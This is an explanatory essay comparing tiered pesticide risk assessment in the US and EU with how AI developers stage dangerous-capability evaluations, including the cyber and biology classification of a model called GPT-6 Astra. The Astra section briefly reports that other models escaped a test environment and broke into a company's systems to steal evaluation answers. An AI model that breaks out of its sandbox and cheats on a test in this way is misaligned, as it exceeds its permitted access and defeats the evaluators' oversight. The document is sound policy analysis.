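EPA's staff calculate a risk quotient by dividing an estimate of exposure by an estimate of toxicity. EPA's archived page *Initiative to Revise the Ecological Assessment Process for Pesticides* calls the quotient a "simple, screening-level estimate" for telling high-risk situations from low-risk ones. A quotient of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm, and it doesn't show how many ponds would be affected or how many animals would die in them. The quotient's main advantage is that two people with the same inputs get the same answer, so a company can usually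 predict whether it will need further studies.

### From single bees to whole colonies

EPA used to assess pesticides' risks to bees mostly by describing possible effects in words. In 2011 it began to estimate exposure numerically and relate it to effects on individual bees and whole colonies. The resulting system has three tiers, according to EPA's *How We Assess Risks to Pollinators*.

In Tier I, laboratory staff test individual adult bees and larvae. They find the dose that kills half of them by contact or in food, look for effects from repeated doses, and measure how long dried residue on leaves stays toxic. EPA divides a high estimate of exposure by the most sensitive of these results, so that a product that passes is very likely to be safe for bees. If the quotient is too high, the company can supply better exposure data or change the proposed use, for instance by not spraying while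 the crop is in flower, before moving to a bigger study.

In Tier II, researchers move to testing colonies. They enclose some colonies in tents with a treated crop, and let others fly freely but feed them syrup or pollen containing a known amount of the pesticide. They also measure how much of the pesticide is in the pollen and nectar of treated plants. If serious doubts remain, EPA may require a Tier III field study, in which bees forage freely around a treated crop and researchers monitor the colony for months, including whether it survives the winter.

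Colony studies measure effects on the colony as a whole, which laboratory tests can't. A colony may replace the foragers it loses and do well, or it may fail because bees that looked healthy could no longer find their way home. A full field study is more realistic but less controlled. Bees can fly several kilometres to feed, so researchers may not know how much they visited the treated crop. If the colony thrives, the pesticide may be harmless, or the bees may have fed mostly on other plants.

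### Safety factors in Europe

The EU also assesses pesticides' effects on aquatic life in tiers, as *Effects of a realistic pesticide spraying sequence for apple crop* (Mohr, Meinecke and colleagues, 2023) describes. Tier 1 consists of laboratory tests on single species. Assessors divide the most sensitive result by a safety factor to get the regulatory acceptable concentration, the highest they will accept in water at the edge of a field. The usual factor is 100 for an acute LC50 in fish or invertebrates, and 10 for a long-term no-effect concentration. The predicted concentration in the water must be below this limit.

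The invented orchard insecticide has an LC50 of 5 micrograms per litre. Its acceptable concentration under the European rule would be 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05 micrograms per litre, while EPA's acute level of concern corresponds to 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 micrograms per litre. The European trigger is therefore 50 times lower for the same water-flea study. European law isn't necessarily 50 times stricter overall, because the two systems also estimate exposure differently, but far more products will fail a European first tier.

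A company whose product fails Tier 1 can reduce the exposure, for instance with nozzles that produce less drift, or pay for higher-tier studies. These include tests on more species and studies in mesocosms, which are artificial ponds or streams stocked with a community of plants and animals. Since a mesocosm study leaves less uncertainty about how other species would react, assessors use a smaller safety factor, usually between 2 and 4. Suppose a mesocosm study of the insecticide finds no lasting effect at 0.6 micrograms per litre, and the factor is 3. The acceptable concentration is then 0.2 micrograms per litre, four times the one based on laboratory tests, and a product with a predicted concentration of 0.15 that failed Tier 1 would now pass.

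The standard of harm can also change between tiers. When assessors set an acceptable concentration from a mesocosm study, they can allow a population to decline as long as it recovers within a certain time. A product may therefore pass a higher tier partly because assessors have accepted some temporary damage.

The choice of species matters at least as much as the safety factor. Water fleas are the standard aquatic invertebrate for testing, but they are insensitive to neonicotinoids, a widely used group of insecticides that kills many aquatic insects. A first tier that tested only water fleas could have cleared these products by a wide margin. Schriever, Jene and colleagues (2025) note in *The European regulatory system for plant protection products* that the EU has required insecticides to be tested on additional species, such as midge larvae, for about 20 years. Schriever and her co-authors,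 who work for BASF, Syngenta, Bayer and a German trade association, cite this requirement as evidence that the system adapts when scientists find a gap.

### Did the thresholds protect streams?

If a product passes the first tier, nobody normally runs the later tests on it, so the sequence produces no evidence about what the first tier missed. Researchers have to get that evidence in other ways, and German scientists have done so both by dosing artificial streams and by sampling real ones.

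Mohr and colleagues, from the German Environment Agency, built eight indoor streams, each a 74-metre loop stocked with plants, snails, insect larvae and other invertebrates. They shortened the record of one season's spraying in apple orchards near Lake Constance to 17 products containing 17 active ingredients in total. They dosed four of the streams on 19 days between April and July, using the concentration regulators had judged acceptable for each pesticide. The other four got tap water.

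In the treated streams, Mohr and colleagues found significant effects on invertebrates, plants and the film of algae on surfaces, mostly in the second half of the experiment. The numbers of some species also varied more among the treated streams than among the untreated ones, which the researchers took as a sign of general disturbance. They couldn't trace the effects to particular pesticides. Four streams per group is a small sample, but the animals' exposure was hardly exaggerated. The first water samples after dosing with the fungicide dithianon, taken four hours later, contained only about 5% of the intended concentration.

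The researchers controlled the concentrations, so the result is hard to attribute to farmers not following the label. The experiment points to a gap in the approval process, because assessors consider mixtures within a product but not the series of products that a grower uses on the same orchard between spring and harvest. Exposure to seventeen individually acceptable concentrations in sequence may be unacceptable overall.

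For the much larger field study, researchers sampled more than 100 small streams across twelve German states in 2018 and 2019. They took ordinary water samples and also used automatic samplers that started when the water rose after heavy rain, which washes pesticides off the fields. The automatic samples contained up to ten times as much pesticide as ordinary ones from the same place. In *Pesticides threaten vulnerable invertebrates in streams*, Liess and Schreiner report that concentrations exceeded regulatory thresholds in 80% of the agricultural streams. They concluded that pesticides were the most important pressure on vulnerable invertebrates such as mayflies and caddisflies, and that protecting them would require thresholds 5 to 40 times lower, depending on the substance.

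That makes two separate criticisms. If streams contain more pesticide than the threshold allows, the exposure estimate was too low or somebody broke the rules. If concentrations below the threshold still harm animals, the toxicity tests or safety factors were inadequate. Replacing the water flea with a more sensitive species would help only with the toxicity problem.

Industry disputes both criticisms. Schriever and colleagues compared published measurements with the concentrations that regulators' models predict and found that the measurements exceeded predictions only slightly and occasionally, for a few substances and settings. They attribute much of the contamination to wastewater and spills, which pesticide approval doesn't cover. They also cite several comparisons with mesocosms in which thresholds based on standard laboratory species proved protective, and similar comparisons between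 laboratory and field studies of earthworms. They blame the decline in insects mainly on changes in land use, and mention a pesticide-free stream in a German nature reserve where insect numbers fell by more than 80% over 42 years.

The trade association also paid for a reanalysis of the German stream data. In *Is Agricultural Pesticide Pressure of Prime Relevance*, Hommen, Claßen and colleagues objected that the original researchers had relied on an index designed to detect pesticide damage, based on the share of animals thought to be vulnerable to pesticides. When they analysed the whole invertebrate community instead, pesticides explained 1.3% of the variation among agricultural streams, which was not statistically significant. Oxygen, acidity, current speed and the condition of the stream bed mattered more. But their eight best factors together explained only 12%, so the 1.3% is weaker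 evidence against the importance of pesticides than it first appears.

Nguyen, Schreiner and Schäfer, in *Robustness of pesticide and other environmental stressors as key drivers*, then reanalysed the data from 101 of the streams. Two of the three had worked on the original study, but they could reproduce its results only after asking the main authors about steps that the paper hadn't described. The original analysis had also included water samples taken after the invertebrates were collected, and pesticide that reached a stream after that point can't have affected them. When they used only the earlier samples, pesticide toxicity by itself explained 27% of the variation in the pesticide index, down from 36%. When they also considered other pressures, phosphorus explained more of the variation than pesticide toxicity did.

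Nguyen and colleagues still found that pesticides were among the main pressures when they repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the data with five statistical methods. When they used only samples taken before the invertebrates were collected and left out exceptionally high peaks, all five methods ranked pesticide toxicity among the top three pressures, including for a general index based on mayflies, stoneflies and caddisflies. With the peaks included, it was among the top five. These results address much of the complaint about the choice of index, but they don't show that pesticides are the dominant pressure. A correlation across streams is also weak support for lowering a particular threshold by a factor of 5 or 40.

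Swiss figures look much milder than the German ones. Knauer (2016), in *Pesticides in surface waters*, compared the cantons' monitoring data from 2005 to 2012 with the acceptable concentrations of 60 pesticides. No measurement exceeded the limit for 44 of them, and the other 16 exceeded it at some sites. Part of the contrast with Germany may come from sampling, since routine monitoring often misses the peaks after rain. But Knauer also counted pesticides, whereas the German researchers counted streams, and a stream fails if even one pesticide in it is over the limit. Even if each of the 76 pesticides they looked for had a 98% chance of staying within its limit in a given stream, independently of the others, about 78% of streams (1 − 0.98⁷⁶) would have at least one exceedance.

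The evidence suggests that first-tier tests predict the effects of a single product reasonably well, at least when they include a sensitive species. The better-supported criticism is that streams receive many products, both at once and in succession. Schriever and colleagues concede that current assessments of mixtures leave out successive sprays and effects across a whole landscape. A fourth or fifth tier for each product would not fix this, because it would still test products one at a time.

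### The arithmetic of testing in stages

A calculation with illustrative figures shows when testing in stages is worthwhile, whether the tests concern bees or, as in EPA's two-tier screening programme, effects on hormones. In this example, 1,000 products need testing, and 5% of them, or 50, are hazardous enough that a regulator would want to restrict them. A first-tier test costs one unit per product and flags 95% of the hazardous products and 20% of the harmless ones. A second-tier test costs 50 units per product and, for simplicity, is assumed to be always correct.

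On average, the first tier flags 47.5 of the 50 hazardous products (95%) and 190 of the 950 harmless ones (20%), so 237.5 products go on to the second tier. The total cost is 1,000 units for the first tier plus 50 × 237.5 for the second, or 12,875. Giving every product the second-tier test would cost 50,000. Testing in stages therefore costs nearly three quarters less, but misses 2.5 hazardous products on average.

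Most of the flagged products are harmless, with about four false alarms for every real hazard. This is tolerable because the second tier clears the harmless ones. A company may resent paying 50 units to prove its product is harmless, but the public is no worse off. The second tier can't correct a first-tier miss, because a product that isn't flagged doesn't go on to second-tier testing.

| Products that are hazardous | Hazards the first tier catches | Products sent on | Hazards missed | Total cost |
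|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 238 | 2.5 | 12,875 |
| 5% | 70% | 225 | 15 | 12,250 |
| 90% | 95% | 875 | 45 | 44,750 |

If the first tier catches only 70% of the 50 hazardous products, the other 15 go on sale with no further tests. The total cost falls slightly because fewer products go on to the expensive stage. A regulator who looked only at the budget and the length of the queue would think the system had improved.

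The saving also depends on hazardous products being rare. If 90% of the products are hazardous, 875 of the 1,000 go on to the second tier and the cost is 44,750 units, only about a tenth less than testing everything fully. The first tier also misses 45 hazardous products, though it is just as accurate as before. It would then make more sense to skip the first tier and go straight to the expensive test. This case may be the better comparison for AI models that developers have made as capable as possible.

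A regulator can catch more hazards by setting the trigger lower, but this also causes more false alarms. Suppose a lower trigger catches 99% of the hazardous products but flags 40% of the harmless ones. If 5% of 1,000 products are hazardous, about 430 now go on to the next test, and the total cost rises from 12,875 to 22,475 units. The regulator catches two more hazardous products on average for the extra 9,600 units, or one for every 4,800. That may be worth the money if the product would poison a river, but not if it would cause mild rashes. The right trigger therefore depends on how much harm a missed product would do as well as on the accuracy of the test.

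To choose a trigger sensibly, though, the regulator needs to know how often the first tier misses hazardous products, and testing only the flagged products won't reveal this. The regulator could instead run the second-tier tests on a random sample of products that passed the first. With the 70% test, 775 products pass, 15 of them hazardous. Fully testing 50 of the 775 would cost 2,500 units and have nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one hazardous product. The rule for microbial pesticides doesn't require random checks, so evidence of misses has to come from people who sample streams after the products are in use.

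## Staged evaluation of AI models and how well early tests predict later ones

Frontier AI developers also use cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones. A pesticide company whose product fails the first tier can run more tests or reduce exposure. An AI developer whose model does worryingly well on early tests often does both at once, because the later tests may take longer than the company is willing to wait. The early results therefore often determine whether the developer takes precautions.

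### The developers' stages

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met this standard if its improvement on automated tests in risky fields was equivalent to at least four times more effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. It also met the standard if six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted this in calendar time because it had no way to measure the progress itself. If neither condition was met, no further testing was necessary, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

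Each new model was compared with the last fully tested one, so small improvements could add up to trigger another full test. Two successive models that each doubled effective compute would together reach the factor of four. The six-month trigger has no real equivalent in chemical law. A model can become more dangerous without being changed, because people find better ways to use it.

In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold even after outsiders improved it with widely available methods. The threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the company couldn't show that a model was safely below the threshold, it would treat it as above and apply stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. It did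 this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, even after knowledge tests, expert red-teaming and trials with human participants.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open up unprecedented new routes. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Staff begin with "scalable evaluations", automated tests whose scores are used as a proxy for the dangerous ability. They can then use "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, to check the automated results.

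The first version of the framework also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped in 2025. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* acknowledges that nearly every decent model was already at least Medium, but it still treats the change as a loss because the lower levels let outsiders compare models that were all below High.

In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" below its main thresholds to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to the post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The main thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, 2026).

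Google assesses every new frontier model against these levels before its first outside release. It may make an exception for a small group of trusted testers, much as EPA requires no permit for trials on a few acres. For later versions of the model, staff start with a simpler check of its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the danger tests. They do a full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

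The full assessment relies on "early warning evaluations". Google sets an alert threshold for each critical level, which a model is meant to trigger if it might reach that level before the next full assessment. Staff then work out how close the model is to the critical level and plan a response. If they think it is still far away, they may reset the alert threshold. EPA, by contrast, uses the same acute level of concern for fish, 0.5, for every pesticide, even if the manufacturer is sure that a slightly higher value would be safe.

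Government institutes have no compulsory test sequence of their own. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests run since November 2023 in fields that matter to national security. In cybersecurity, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that by May 2026 the institute had found that the length of cyber task a model could finish alone was doubling every few months. The institute depends on developers for access and time. When it examined how easily people could monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it completed four quick tests but not the slower ones in which the model carries out long tasks by itself, and noted that it had limited time.

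### Anthropic gives up on preset levels

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and newer models came out before such studies finished.

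The tiered system failed in an unusual way. The first tier flagged almost everything, and the second was too slow to confirm or rule out a hazard while people were still using the flagged model.

Anthropic also had two reasons that had little to do with testing. It thought American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

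Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps several thresholds but no longer tries to detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed them. It recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not significantly raise the chance of catastrophe, and that third parties ideally judge whether the argument is good enough. The threshold for automated AI research does include numbers. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. No benchmark can establish the second condition, because it requires judging the whole company's progress and its causes.

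In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They thought this made the company more likely to release a dangerous model. On closer reading, they viewed the new policy more favorably. The old promise had an exception if competitors went ahead without similar safeguards, and the reviewers preferred an honest statement of limits to a commitment the company would not keep. They also valued the new periodic reports on overall risk. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, and they noted that Anthropic would still mostly be assessing its own work.

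Williams and Freund also describe an incentive problem in the old policy. Crossing a threshold could require very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. A pesticide company has the same motive, but EPA's staff calculate the risk quotient.

Vague wording made this worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria a few months before the rewrite. Anthropic's old policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Anthropic blames the ambiguity in its policy on the immature science of evaluation, which is surely part of the cause. But even with better science, evaluators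 could not have determined whether a model would "significantly help" a novice unless someone had first decided how much help was significant.

### How OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra

The stages worked more smoothly for cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's actions and reasoning even during tests. It was cautious because other OpenAI models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cyber evaluation.

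OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September, the day of release, and classed the model as Critical. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A hardened system has added layers of protection against attack.

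The card compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the first two of these tests, and Irregular, an outside security company, ran the others.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out what programs do without seeing their source code (best of four tries) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
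| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks with many steps | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On another benchmark, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component, Astra scored 100% at the lowest effort setting. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than Sol.

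In the expensive tests, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to break into them. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. The browser took 29 hours, and the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which it did in another 12 hours.

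Two successful attacks are impressive, but the definition refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. The classification therefore depends on judgment as well as scores, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. That seems right for a model that can break into a current browser unaided, even if it does not fully meet the definition.

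The early and later cyber tests at least gave results in the same direction, probably because the tests are so similar. Both have a model attack software on a computer, as it would in a real crime. The later tests mainly add harder targets and more time.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

A biology benchmark is much further from the harm it is supposed to predict. OpenAI uses four question sets to judge whether a model has High capability, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. For three of them, the threshold is about the 80th percentile of expert scores. The fourth tests tacit knowledge, which people usually learn only by doing the work, and its threshold is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

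| Question set | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI treated it as High but acknowledged that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had already found that an earlier, unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0% (±0.3 points) on the virology test, higher than every expert.

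If such scores predicted harm well, novices with a leading model should do far better in the laboratory than novices without one. The research organization Active Site tested this in a randomized trial between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks based on work in a virology laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use AI models. Four of the 77 with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

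The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher. Active Site would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

The individual tasks are more informative. People with AI did better on four of the five, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The pooled estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped a little, helped quite a lot, or slightly hindered people.

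Trials that use written or computer-based tasks find larger effects. In 2025, Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with ordinary internet access averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. In early 2026, researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere reported that novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on a range of computer-based biology tasks (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9).

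The estimated advantage was about four times for the computer tasks, two and a half times for written plans and 1.4 times for laboratory work. The three studies used different people, models and measures, so the exact ratios are not comparable. Their order makes sense, though, because a chatbot can write most of an answer or a plan but can't do the physical work, and a novice may not notice the mistakes that the chatbot would need to be told about. Question sets leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard, so they seem to exaggerate the danger of what novices can do with a model's help.

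None of this evidence shows that Astra is safe, which OpenAI released a year after the laboratory trial ended. A solvent stays the same during a two-year rat study, but by the time a laboratory trial of AI ends, many people have stopped using the models it tested, so evaluators have to guess how much better current models would do.

### Do the cheap tests err on the safe side?

The first tier of chemical testing deliberately exaggerates the danger by using high exposure estimates and large safety factors. AI developers build in some similar caution. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, on the assumption that the model might have known it. This changed the result of the tacit-knowledge test. The model's raw score of 63.3%, equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, was well below the 80% threshold, but counting refusals as correct raised it to the equivalent of 54, or 90%. SecureBio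 leaves refused questions out of its scores, which on these figures would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The model exceeds the threshold under either method, but a developer that reported the raw score would have placed it below. That lower score would have resulted from training the model to refuse, which someone with a stolen copy might be able to undo.

Other errors make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities" because better prompts, further training, different software tools or longer runs might bring out more. In the browser test, for example, the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after 24 hours.

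The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a system on each independent try. Evaluators who let it try ten times will see no success 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). A criminal who lets it try 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), and will know when an attempt has worked. The evaluators' result is correct, but it applies to a user who makes far fewer attempts than the criminal.

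An evaluation can also miss an ability because of the test's format. OpenAI recently retired a test in which a model had to pick out the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, while its predecessor had scored 7.6%. Picking one of the five at random would be right about 20% of the time. The model hadn't been told how many proteins to choose, so the zero probably reflects the test's format more than Astra's grasp of biology. A regulator who saw only the score would have been reassured, because it was well below the 30% threshold.

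Google DeepMind warns that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that outsiders will try much harder than Google does. In that area it can also check whether its own work has sped up, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

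Biology benchmarks therefore seem to overstate what a novice can do with a model, and they may understate what the model can do for a skilled and persistent user. The laboratory trial may also understate the latter somewhat. In the study of computer-based tasks, the AI models often scored higher by themselves than the novices using them did, so the novices weren't making full use of the models. People who practised for a year might do better in the laboratory than Active Site's volunteers did in a summer.

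A fixed safety factor would be a remedy, but nobody knows how large it should be for AI. Pesticide regulators can compare laboratory results with results from artificial ponds for many substances and see how often a factor of 100 was enough. To make a similar comparison for AI, researchers would need to put models of varying ability, including some that fail the early tests, through the same laboratory trial. Only a few laboratory trials have been run so far, mostly on the best models of their day.

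### When every new model trips the first test

A first tier that flags nine products in ten saves only about a tenth of the cost of testing everything fully, as calculated earlier. Frontier models are now close to that point in biology. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as a High biological risk in 2025 as a precaution. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests.

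In practice, developers sometimes assume that a flagged model's hazard is real and add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions, instead of running a laboratory trial. An orchard company does much the same when it leaves an unsprayed strip beside the water instead of paying for a bigger study. This can be sensible, and Anthropic found the cost of its Level 3 safeguards reasonable. But safety then depends on the safeguards, which need their own tests, and the size of the hazard remains unknown. The filters may also block legitimate biologists' questions.

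Developers can also replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI has already dropped the two cyber evaluations it used for the High threshold, and is considering dropping two of its four biology tests, the ones on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols. Astra passed both, so without them the same model would have one pass and one fail instead of three passes out of four. Retiring a test that has become too easy is reasonable, but outsiders need to see results from the old and new tests side by side for a while to know whether the standard has changed. OpenAI did publish final results for two other biology tests that it was retiring.

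Early tests can still save work at the next capability level. OpenAI has four newer tests of biological prediction for Critical biological capability, and Astra fell short of the thresholds on all of them, so the company kept its High safeguards and did not add Critical ones. How reassuring this is depends on the thresholds, which OpenAI says are difficult to set. It chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it has no trial showing that a model below them is safe in expert hands.

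Staged testing also saves time on minor updates. If a developer makes 20 versions of a model in a year and a full assessment takes four weeks of specialists' time, assessing every version would take 80 weeks. If a quick check sent only three versions on to the full assessment, the total would fall to 12 weeks, plus the time spent on the checks. Google's test for material changes and Anthropic's old fourfold rule both work this way. They suit a regulator better than a danger benchmark that every flagship model passes, because most updates are small.

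For flagship models, it would make more sense to start the slow study before the quick tests are finished. Medical researchers already run "platform" trials, which keep the same staff, procedures and control group and add new treatments as they appear. A standing laboratory trial could do the same with AI, adding each major model as soon as its developer had a version ready to test. The tasks would still take weeks, but researchers wouldn't have to spend months designing a study and recruiting people each time. The results would also show whether each generation of models helped novices more than the last.

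## What an approval covers: versions and permitted uses

A test result is useful only if people receive the product that the company tested, or something very close to it. A laboratory can check this for a pesticide by analysing its contents, but checking it for an AI model is much harder.

### Substances and products

The EU decides on pesticides at two levels, first active substances and then products. No member state can authorize a product based on a substance that the Commission hasn't approved, according to *New active substance approval*, a guide from the Dutch regulator Ctgb.

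Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009), the Commission approves a substance only if at least one member state could probably authorize at least one product containing it, for at least one "representative use". If a company chooses spraying wheat as that use, the approval doesn't settle whether the substance is acceptable on greenhouse strawberries, which workers pick by hand soon after spraying. A member state decides that when it assesses the strawberry product. The European Union approves substances centrally to give people in every country the same protection. To save work on product authorizations, the rules let companies apply to several countries at once and sometimes require a country to recognize another's authorization, as BVL's *Regulations in the European Union* explains.

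The second level matters partly because a product's other ingredients can be harmful too. Many glyphosate weedkillers used to contain a detergent made from tallow that helped the glyphosate get into leaves. The detergent was more toxic to fish than the glyphosate, and the EU banned it from glyphosate products in 2016.

A base model is a bit like an active substance, and the chatbots and coding agents built on it are like products. The EU AI Act similarly sets separate duties for companies that provide models and companies that build them into systems, though the Commission does not approve models before sale. As with the detergent, testing one part alone may miss a hazard. A model that can only answer questions may do nothing alarming in tests, but it could cause harm once someone gives it a web browser, a password and a week to work.

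### Isolates and chemical relatives

US rules on microbial pesticides are stricter about identity. The Code of Federal Regulations treats each new isolate (a strain grown from a particular sample) as a new active ingredient, even if EPA has already registered another isolate of the same species. Each new isolate needs its own identifier and registration. The rule makes sense because some strains of the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* kill caterpillars, while others kill mosquito larvae.

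The company may not have to repeat every study. It can use data from another isolate if it establishes "sufficient similarity", which the rule doesn't define. It must also deposit a sample in a recognized culture collection, which keeps it for as long as the registration lasts. For a genetically modified microbe, EPA can ask for more information, including which genes the company added or deleted, what new traits it expects, whether the change is stable, and whether it could spread to other microbes.

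For ordinary chemicals, the equivalent is read-across, in which a company uses data on one substance to predict the hazard of a similar one. Under REACH, the company has to explain why the similarity should hold for the effect being predicted. ECHA can reject the argument and demand the missing study on the substance itself.

Read-across can go badly wrong even with very similar molecules. Pentane, hexane and heptane are chains of five, six and seven carbon atoms, but the body turns hexane into a compound that damages nerves. Shoe workers who breathed hexane from glue lost feeling in their hands and feet. Pentane and heptane cause little or no such damage, so a toxicologist with good data on those two might reasonably, but wrongly, expect hexane to be much the same.

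Under FIFRA, EPA can rely largely on existing data to register a product that is identical or substantially similar to one already registered, or that differs only in ways that would not significantly increase the risk. The company also certifies upper and lower limits for each ingredient. If a weedkiller is nominally 41% active ingredient, the standard limits are 3% of that figure either way, or 39.8% to 42.2%. An inspector can buy a bottle and check whether its contents fall within the certified limits.

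Nobody knows how to set limits like these for an AI model. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can show that two copies are identical, because it almost certainly changes if a single number in the file does. If the files differ, the size of the difference is a poor guide to how differently the models will behave. A model's name doesn't establish which version somebody tested, either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those published at launch. Developers could at least follow the example of the culture collections by keeping every released version under tight security, so that evaluators could compare versions later.

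### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval regulation workable, and the first is an identifiable product. In medicine the product is a molecule that stays the same, so a regulator can combine the evidence about it. If 10,000 patients take one drug and 30 develop liver damage, the regulator has a decent estimate of the risk. If each patient had taken a slightly different drug, the regulator couldn't pool the cases this way.

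The risks also have to be measurable. Doctors know most of the ways a drug can hurt people and have established tests for them, and drug trials are often large enough to estimate how common the harms are. The regulator must be able to see that testing is happening, which is fairly easy when companies register drugs before testing them on people and the trials take place in hospitals. It also helps that unapproved medicines are hard to sell in secret, partly because insurers won't pay for them, and that there are few enough companies to track.

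Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI fits several of these conditions badly. Developers, their customers and outsiders can all alter a model in ways that change its risks. Some of the feared harms have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from past cases. Red-teamers mostly look for dangers people have already imagined, much as the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis left out a severe enough fall in house prices. A developer might also build or test a model without telling the regulator, although the largest training runs use so much computing power that a data-centre operator may notice. Thieves could also steal and use an unreleased model, whereas an abandoned drug usually does no harm.

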